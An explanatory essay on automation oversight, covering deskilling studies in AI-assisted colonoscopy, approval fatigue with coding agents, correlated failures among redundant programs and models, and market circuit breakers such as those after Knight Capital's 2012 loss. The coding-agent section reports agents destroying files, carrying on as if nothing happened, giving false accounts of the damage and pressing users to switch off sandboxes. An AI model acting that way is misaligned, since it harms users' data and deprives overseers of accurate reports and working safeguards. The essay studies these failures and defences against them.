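Suppose an agent now makes the 400 payments a day that ten clerks used to make, and the company keeps one clerk to check them. If the agent gets one payment in 4,000 wrong, the checker will encounter an error every ten working days on average. If the company halves the agent's error rate, the interval grows to twenty working days, and the checker has even less reason to expect that the next payment is wrong.

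This hazard did not exist while the clerks made the payments themselves. Entering invoices kept them attentive and in practice, and taught them each supplier's habits. Managers of human clerks also forget how to do the work, but their staff still know how. Automation can leave a company with nobody who knows, although the loss may take years to appear. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

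### Doctors who work with AI

Loss of skill is easier to predict than to measure. Together with loss of the ability to oversee agents, it accounts for 21.3% of the workplace scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues collected, but those are mostly predictions. There are measurements from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics record the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

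*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

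The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. With AI, the rate was 25.3%, not significantly different from the rate before its introduction.

The study was observational, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during it, in January 2022. The clinics then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall. The clinics with the highest initial rates declined most, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The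 average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous.

It is also uncertain whether the doctors lost skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused when working without them. The result for the patient is the same either way, but a lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

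A Norwegian trial supports that reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after, which was not significantly different from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

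The trial does not rule out a small loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and doctors judged the size of polyps by eye. But for the experienced group, the results are compatible with a drop in the odds of at most 24% after the AI was removed, which is smaller than the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days. They also cite a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

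In all of these clinics a doctor still carried out every examination. When an agent takes over a whole task, people no longer practice it or need to pay attention, and the colonoscopy results provide little evidence about what happens after several years of that.

### Approving what an agent does

Users of coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer, have a job much like that of the Therac-25's operators. The program around the model often stops to ask permission before it changes a file or runs a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the approval fatigue that results. A session can involve hundreds of steps, so frequent requests delay the work. Users often approve everything without reading it or switch on "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"), in which the agent stops asking.

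The researchers collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. In 158 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as erasing a home directory. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. In the reports of harm and attacks that showed whether the files or secrets were recoverable, 40% of the losses were permanent. Such reports cannot show what share of requests users approve, or how often they approve a harmful one, because people seldom report an approval that caused no trouble.

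Users can approve harmful actions even when they are not tired. Suppose an agent asks to run a routine command that assembles a program from its parts, and an attacker has tampered with one of the parts so that the command also copies the user's login key. The request shows only the routine command, so even a careful reader would approve it. The user also cannot depend on the agent to report the damage. Where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of what had happened in 11%.

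Requests can also lead people to remove other protections, much as factory workers climb over fences that get in their way. Some coding agents run commands in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and ask to rerun a command outside it when the sandbox blocks it. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off.

If a human assistant asked for permission hundreds of times a day, their employer would soon give them either more authority or a different job. Employers can extend trust to a person gradually because they know roughly what that person will do with it. A coding agent's first harmful request may come after 999 harmless ones and look like them.

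### Drills, rotation and better displays

Many of these problems have proposed remedies, several from Bainbridge. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

In experiments she cites, simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach people to recognise some faults, provided that the fault showed in steady readings. This training did not prepare them for unfamiliar faults or teach them what to do next. Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so they have to teach general ways of solving problems. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work. But drills cost money, and a company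 that replaces ten clerks to save on wages may be reluctant to pay the remaining one to practise.

The Polish study weakens the case for rotation. Its doctors were in effect rotating already, because they worked without AI in nearly half of the examinations after its introduction. Their unaided detection rate still fell, if the study is right. The Norwegian doctors, who stopped using AI altogether, performed about as well as before. Longer periods without AI might therefore work better than alternating days, but neither study tested this.

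Better displays make errors easier to see. AECL eventually replaced the Therac-25's cryptic error codes with meaningful messages, and made every fault in the dose-measuring system require a full reset. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She also doubted that operators would watch even a good display if the system seldom failed.

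Some experimental evidence comes from coding agents. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, shows what each command did and lets the agent undo it. The user decides at the end which changes to keep. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as with the usual arrangement, and interrupted the user less.

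This is good evidence that a system can ask fewer questions without making the agent less useful. It does not yet show that people read the remaining questions more carefully, and a long list of changes at the end of a session could tire a reviewer too. Holding back changes cannot recover a password that has already left the computer, so YoloFS still asks before an agent opens sensitive files.

All of these remedies work only if a person has time to act. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable if a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. She required a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

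## Why copies and separately built systems make the same mistakes, from 1986

If people are poor at watching an automatic system, engineers can have a second one watch it, or run several and follow the majority. Both arrangements depend on the systems failing at different times or on different inputs. Copies of one program fail on the same inputs, and programs written by different people often do too.

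### Worn parts and faulty designs

A pipe may have two shutdown valves so that one can close if the other fails. The second valve protects against random failures such as wear, because two valves seldom wear out in the same week. But if the designer gave both valves the same undersized actuator, the part that moves the valve, neither will close when closing takes a lot of force. This is a systematic failure. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, uses such a pair of valves to illustrate common-cause failure.

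Running a second copy of a program on a second computer protects against a broken computer, but an error in the program is in both copies, and the same input triggers it in both. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of duplicate hardware therefore does not automatically carry over to software.

Lundteigen separates the root cause of a shared failure from its coupling factor. The root cause of the valves' failure is the undersized actuator, and the coupling factor is the decision to fit the same type to both. A company that replaces ten clerks with ten copies of one agent adds a strong coupling factor, even if each copy does the job better than the person it replaced.

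### A thousand workers who err together

Suppose n workers each do one task, and each has probability p of getting it wrong. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the workers tend to err together. The spread around that number depends on r, the correlation between any two workers' errors. An r of 0 means any two workers' errors are independent, and an r of 1 means the workers are always all right or all wrong.

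Each worker contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Each worker also forms a pair with n − 1 others, and each of these pairings adds r times that amount. The total is:

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean. For 1,000 workers who each err once in 100 tasks, the results are:

| Correlation r | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent workers |
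|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | about 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

When the correlation r is 0, nearly every round of tasks has between 4 and 16 errors. When r is 1, 99 rounds in 100 have no errors and the other has 1,000. Even an r of 0.1 produces many rounds with few or no errors and a few rounds with very many. Average accuracy, the figure buyers usually compare, is 99% in all three cases.

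The last column, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], is the number of independent workers equivalent to n workers with correlation r. It matters when workers vote or average their answers. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.1, any number of workers is equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

The correlation depends on the work as well as the model. Copies that process unrelated invoices may show little correlation for months, until a large supplier changes its layout and the copies start making the same mistake. A company that estimated r from those months would have set it far too low.

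### The beta factor

Safety engineers often use a simpler measure, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other channels. A channel is a set of parts that can perform the safety function without the others. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires engineers to allow for these common-cause failures, and they usually do so with the beta factor.

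Take two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Now suppose that β is 5%. The probability q of a channel failing is still 0.001, but it splits into a shared part, βq, and a separate part, (1 − β)q:

joint failure = βq + [(1 − β)q]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.0000509

Both channels now fail together about once in 20,000 demands, 51 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared part, so making each channel's separate parts more reliable would hardly reduce the rate.

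A third channel would hardly change the figure either. In the basic model a shared cause disables every channel, so the probability of joint failure stays near one in 20,000 demands. If the channels failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion demands. Lundteigen considers the basic model too pessimistic for three or more channels, because a shared cause might disable only two. A Norwegian refinement halves the probability of failure from a shared cause when any one of three channels is enough to do the job, but the result is still far above one in a billion.

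β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508 provides a checklist of about 40 questions, such as whether the channels use different technology. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the controlling electronics, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They estimated β at 11% to 20% for sensors and valves, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%.

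Those estimates are rough. Among 346 level sensors, 54 had failed dangerously without anyone noticing at the time. Thirteen of these failures came from three shared events, one of which disabled nine sensors. Three ways of calculating β from these records gave 13%, 18% and 24%. All three are above the checklist's maximum, so the industry had probably been too optimistic about its duplicate equipment.

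### Twenty-seven programmers

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to avoid shared software errors through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, several mediocre programs could make one very reliable system, so someone suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

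In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The program had to check fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran the 27 finished programs on a million further cases and compared every output with that of a reference program.

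Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that independent failures at the same rates would have coincided in about 127 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all of those cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also puts them on a line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts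 of a problem are simply harder, and the students gave very similar answers when asked which parts had given them trouble. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged.

Differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately written programs fail together more often than they would by chance. Suppose 99 inputs in 100 are so easy that no program fails on them, and the remaining one is so hard that each program has a 10% chance of failing. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs written by strangers will both fail on one input in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%), a hundred times as often as the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

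The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the experiment shared several faults with others, which weakens the possible objection that most of the programmers were students with little experience. A fairer objection is that the experiment covered only one small problem. The original paper also left open the possibility that several versions might be worth having, provided that nobody calculates their reliability as if they failed independently.

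Testing cannot easily show how often the programs in a particular system fail together. To be reasonably confident that two programs fail together no more than once in a million demands, an engineer needs about three million demands without a joint failure. Aircraft need much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low rates.

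### The same test with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent products, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and asked each to write the program separately in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million cases.

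| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

Joint failures among the agents' programs were 3.7 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, compared with about ten times in 1986. By this measure, the agents' programs were more diverse than the students'. But in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of the agents' 21 faulty programs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases, while no pair of faulty programs from the two universities matched exactly in 1986.

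Using a different agent product made little difference. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65% matched exactly when both came from the same product, and 55% did when they came from different products. Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a small one would cover them.

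Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, whereas the worst single program had failed 10,469 times. Voting removed the effects of rare, severe faults that only one program had, but not those of the mistake that programs shared. The groups that failed mostly failed on the same 419 cases, because at least two of their three members had drawn the wrong circle.

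None of Codex's programs failed. A company that used one of them alone would have done better than the average mixed group, but it could not have known this from the 200 tests, because every program had passed them. Like the 1986 experiment, this one used a single problem, and each combination of product, model and language attempted it only once.

### Models from rival suppliers

Language models show the same tendency on ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. Goel and colleagues (2025) also corrected for chance agreement and found a similar result. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language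 Models* (2026) concludes from this work that having different suppliers is weak evidence that models are independent, and that anyone who needs independent models has to measure how they behave.

Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. If that continues, better models will lower p and raise r. A company would see fewer errors, but the remaining ones would more often affect every supplier's model at once. The study also found that models grading other models' work favoured models similar to themselves. This is a problem for a payments office in which one agent approves what another proposes.

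According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI systems that write and test software, Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Because the resulting programs shared mistakes, a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Copies of the same model do even worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. Errors among agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. By the formula above, ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and the extra 0.4 presumably comes from random variation in the copies' answers. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error, so the other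 nine agents added no detectable accuracy.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher figure for models from different companies. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this is probably an effect of the method. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two people who independently answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

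This weakness is part of a wider dispute. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one assumes independent models would show, and on which models and questions one includes. In the example of the easy and hard inputs, the two strangers' programs fail together a hundred times as often as expected if the baseline ignores difficulty, but exactly as often as expected if the baseline accounts for it.

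Jo's point matters to anyone who wants to blame shared training data, but much less to a company that relies on the systems, because it loses the money whatever the cause. Knight and Leveson likewise observed that, in operation, it is irrelevant why two of their programs fail on the same input.

### When every employer uses the same model

Many separate organisations can also rely on the same model, which is called algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed it for firms that compete to hire. Suppose an algorithm ranks applicants more accurately than any firm's own recruiters, so every firm has a reason to adopt it. If two firms do, the second to hire takes the next name on the same list the first one used, whereas its own recruiters would have ranked the applicants independently. The two firms together can end up with worse hires, even though each made a sensible choice.

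Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied how shared models affect applicants. Suppose that each of three employers wrongly rejects one in ten good applicants. If the employers judge independently, all three reject one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and it judges each applicant the same way every time, all three reject one in ten. The total number of wrong rejections is the same, but they fall on the same people, who have nowhere else to apply. In the researchers' experiments, models that shared training data concentrated their failures on the same people more than models that did not.

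Monoculture can also help applicants. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg model a labour market with many employers and applicants. When every employer scores applicants alike, those who score well receive many offers and can take the job they like best, so more applicants get their first choice. People who can submit only a few applications are also at less of a disadvantage, because further applications to the same scorer would not help them. But employers in the model tend to hire weaker applicants, because nobody corrects the shared scorer's mistakes.

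A shared model may also be so much more accurate than the people it replaces that correlated errors are worth accepting. Suppose 1,000 identical agents, which each err once in 200 tasks and always together, replace 1,000 people who each err independently once in 100. When each does one task, expected errors fall from 10 to 5, but the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to 70.5. A firm that can survive 1,000 errors at once should probably use the agents, but a firm that would go bankrupt should not. Agents are also easier to correct, because one fix can repair every copy, as in some car recalls now, while a manager has to retrain people one at a time.

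People's mistakes are not independent either, as the 1986 experiment shows, so automation raises a correlation that already existed. The studies above don't measure by how much, because they compare people with people or models with models. A study could measure the increase by giving the same invoices to experienced clerks and to copies of an agent, then comparing which invoices each clerk and each copy got wrong.

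### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose a payments office runs two models from different suppliers and pays an invoice only if they agree on the amount. Each model misreads 100 invoices in 10,000. If their errors were independent, they would both misread about one. But suppose they make the same mistake on 60. The office then sends 60 wrong payments instead of the 100 it would have sent with one model, and a person has to check the 80 invoices on which the models disagree.

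That improvement is useful for errors that belong to one supplier, such as a bad update. The office gets it only because it can handle a disagreement safely. Airbus used two programs in this way for the wing flaps and slats of the A310. The flaps and slats disconnected themselves if the programs differed too much, because the aircraft could still land without them. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

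A second supplier also has drawbacks. Hauge and colleagues note that the more kinds of equipment a plant has, the less practice its technicians get with each, which leads to other mistakes. An office with two models must track two sets of updates and permissions, and if the second model is much worse than the first, most disagreements will be false alarms. Two models may also not be much harder for attackers to fool than one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that inputs designed to deceive one model often deceive others with a similar structure.

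A check protects better if it works by a different method than if it only comes from a different supplier. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio by a different method. If these agents and the one that chooses among them all use the same language model, their apparent variety may amount to "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends mixing models from several suppliers and adding conventional programs that calculate a portfolio without a language model. In the payments office, the equivalent is a fixed rule that blocks any payment above the total on the original order. It would have stopped the overpayments on the redesigned invoice, whichever model had read it, because the rule takes its limit from the order.

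## Failures faster than people can stop them, from 1987

A fixed rule can also act faster than any reviewer. Stock exchanges needed that speed early because investors had begun to let computers decide when to sell. The exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which automatically halt activity when a measured quantity, such as a price, passes a limit.

### The crash of 1987

In the 1980s many large investors adopted portfolio insurance, a trading strategy in which a computer model calculated how much stock an investor should hold at each price, with less at lower prices. The strategy limits a single investor's losses, but when many investors follow it, each one's sales push the price down, and the others' models then call for more selling. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) cites a newspaper warning about this from a week before the crash.

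On Monday 19 October 1987, the main US share indices fell by between 18% and 23%. Ten sellers, many of them portfolio insurers, accounted for half the trading in index futures (contracts that track a share index), excluding trades by market makers. The New York Stock Exchange's systems reported trades more than an hour late, so investors did not know whether their orders had gone through. Carlson lists program trading as only one of several causes, along with brokers' demands for cash to cover losses.

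That afternoon the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, mentioned the possibility of a brief trading halt. Rumours of a closure spread, and traders reportedly sold more because they feared being locked into their positions. On Tuesday two Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index futures and options. The suspension seemed to ease the selling, as shares began to recover, then fell again when the futures market reopened.

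A year later the SEC approved a trial of market-wide trading halts. All US exchanges would stop trading shares for at least an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, and for two hours if it fell 400, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Will Allow Trading Halts if Prices Plunge*.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

By 2010 computers were placing orders as well as recommending them. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, with markets already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account in a joint report by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

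The company had set the program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and hold very little. They bought some of the contracts and sold them again, often to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before trading stopped but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program counted this trading as volume, so if volume rose from 50,000 contracts a minute to 150,000, its target rose from 4,500 to 13,500, even if nobody new wanted to buy.

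Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that the high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. They did not have to malfunction to do this, since they followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it.

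By 2:45:28 buyers' orders for the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had an automatic safeguard that stopped all trades for five seconds if a chain of waiting orders was about to push the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders, and an auction then set a new price. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had started.

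The pause did not cover individual shares. Falling prices had set off automatic sell orders that found hardly any buyers. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that Accenture's shares went from about $40 to one cent and back within minutes, and that Apple's sold for almost $100,000 each. More than 20,000 trades were at prices that differed by at least 60% from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, a remedy that few other businesses have.

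### The dispute over causes

The joint report attributed the crash to the large sale combined with unsettled markets. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond and found the data consistent with this explanation. They also built a simulation that produces such a crash.

The US government later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted using a program that changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash, or about five times a second. Those orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini. But he cancelled them at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he admitted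 contributing to an imbalance, not causing the crash on his own. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders placed so far from the current price had little or no relation to later prices, and they consider it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

Bart Yueshen and Albert Menkveld put more emphasis on the links between markets. Traders normally keep a share's price about equal across exchanges by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that these links broke down just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were the first to crash. In this account, the mutual fund company was partly a victim, because it sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, at an estimated extra cost of $98.6 million to $229.8 million. Yueshen still considers the true cause unknown.

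It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some share trades had been arriving with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those trades as late, and prices started to recover right afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again, though they might not have done so without the pause.

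These explanations can all be partly true. Researchers had complete records and years to study them, yet could not agree on what caused a failure that lasted a few minutes. A circuit breaker is a useful safeguard in such a case because it works even when no one knows the cause.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS failed on 1 August 2012.

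SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to send child orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that was due to begin on 1 August. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Technicians installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days. One technician missed the last of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The staged installation probably had little chance of exposing a fault early, because the orders that used the flag were for a programme that had not yet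 begun.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. Senior staff saw the trades pile up almost at once in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

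Knight's engineers looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common and often good response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained Power Peg, and more orders now activated it.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

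### The price of a minute

The calculation for a light curtain in front of a machine multiplies a person's speed by the stopping time. For a financial loss, the equivalent is:

loss = rate of harm × stopping time

Knight's average rate was $460 million ÷ 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, different stopping times would have led to these losses:

| Stopping time | Loss |
|---|---|
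| 45 minutes | $460 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 1 second | $170,000 |

The rate was not constant. It probably rose after the failed repair, and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares, but the table shows how much the delay cost. Knight's staff noticed the problem almost immediately, so a better alarm at 9:30 would have saved little unless someone was also ready to disconnect SMARS before finding the cause. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

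Human traders already posed the hazard of a single ruinous order. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo tried to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The firm lost about 40 billion yen (more than $300 million at the time). A limit on the size of each order guards against this hazard.

Such a limit would not have prevented the losses at Knight, where the average trade was about 100 shares and lost about $115. A person who made the same mistake and entered an order every ten seconds would have made 270 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $31,000, and a colleague might well have asked sooner what they were doing. SMARS made nearly 1,500 trades a second. The new hazard is the rapid repetition of a small error, which only a limit on the total can contain.

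### Limits before, during and after a trade

The SEC had already required such limits in Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Brokers must have automatic controls that keep total orders within preset credit or capital limits and block orders that have erroneous prices or sizes or look like duplicates. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

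Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. Several groups had position limits, but none of those limits were connected to the router, SMARS. Unwanted positions were growing by an average of $148 million a minute, so if Knight had linked the account's $2 million limit to SMARS, the router would have reached it in about a second. A limit that tight might also have stopped the router on ordinary busy days. A simpler check would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

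Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm had missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, much as the Therac-25's makers fixed faults one at a time.

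Broker limits apply to one firm's orders, whereas other interlocks depend on market prices. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause in any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). This rule worked like an emergency stop, because it took effect only after some trades at bad prices had happened. Price bands replaced it from 2013 and work more like a guard. For most large companies' shares, exchanges refuse trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes during most of the day. If the market for a stock stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Such a band would have prevented anyone from selling Accenture shares for a cent moments after they traded near $40.

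Market-wide trading halts are the last layer. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* traces the current rules for them to that crash. The halts apply when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close. The first two normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends the day's trading.

Each interlock covers only what it measures, so a price rule can miss a firm whose ruinous trades don move prices enough to trigger it. Knight spread its trades over 154 stocks, and the SEC counted 37 in which the firm made more than half of the trades and the price moved more than 10%. Conversely, Knight's own limits could not have prevented the flash crash, in which the ordinary trading of many firms combined to cause harm.

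### Whether a halt calms a market or speeds the selling

The main objection to market-wide halts is the magnet effect. If traders expect a halt at a known price, they may rush to sell before it, and their sales bring the halt closer. The evidence is mixed, partly because prices near a threshold are usually falling fast already, so faster selling there may reflect only a bad day and not the approaching halt.

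The exchanges first used the market-wide halts on 27 October 1997. The limits were then falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow, and trading stopped for 30 minutes after the first. When it resumed, the Dow fell the remaining 200 points in 24 minutes and the market closed early. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report, found mixed evidence of a magnet effect before the first halt and concluded that there might have been one before the second. Several firms that traded by computer model told the staff that they had not sold more as the limits approached, because their models took no account of halts. Any rush to sell before the halts therefore probably came from people.

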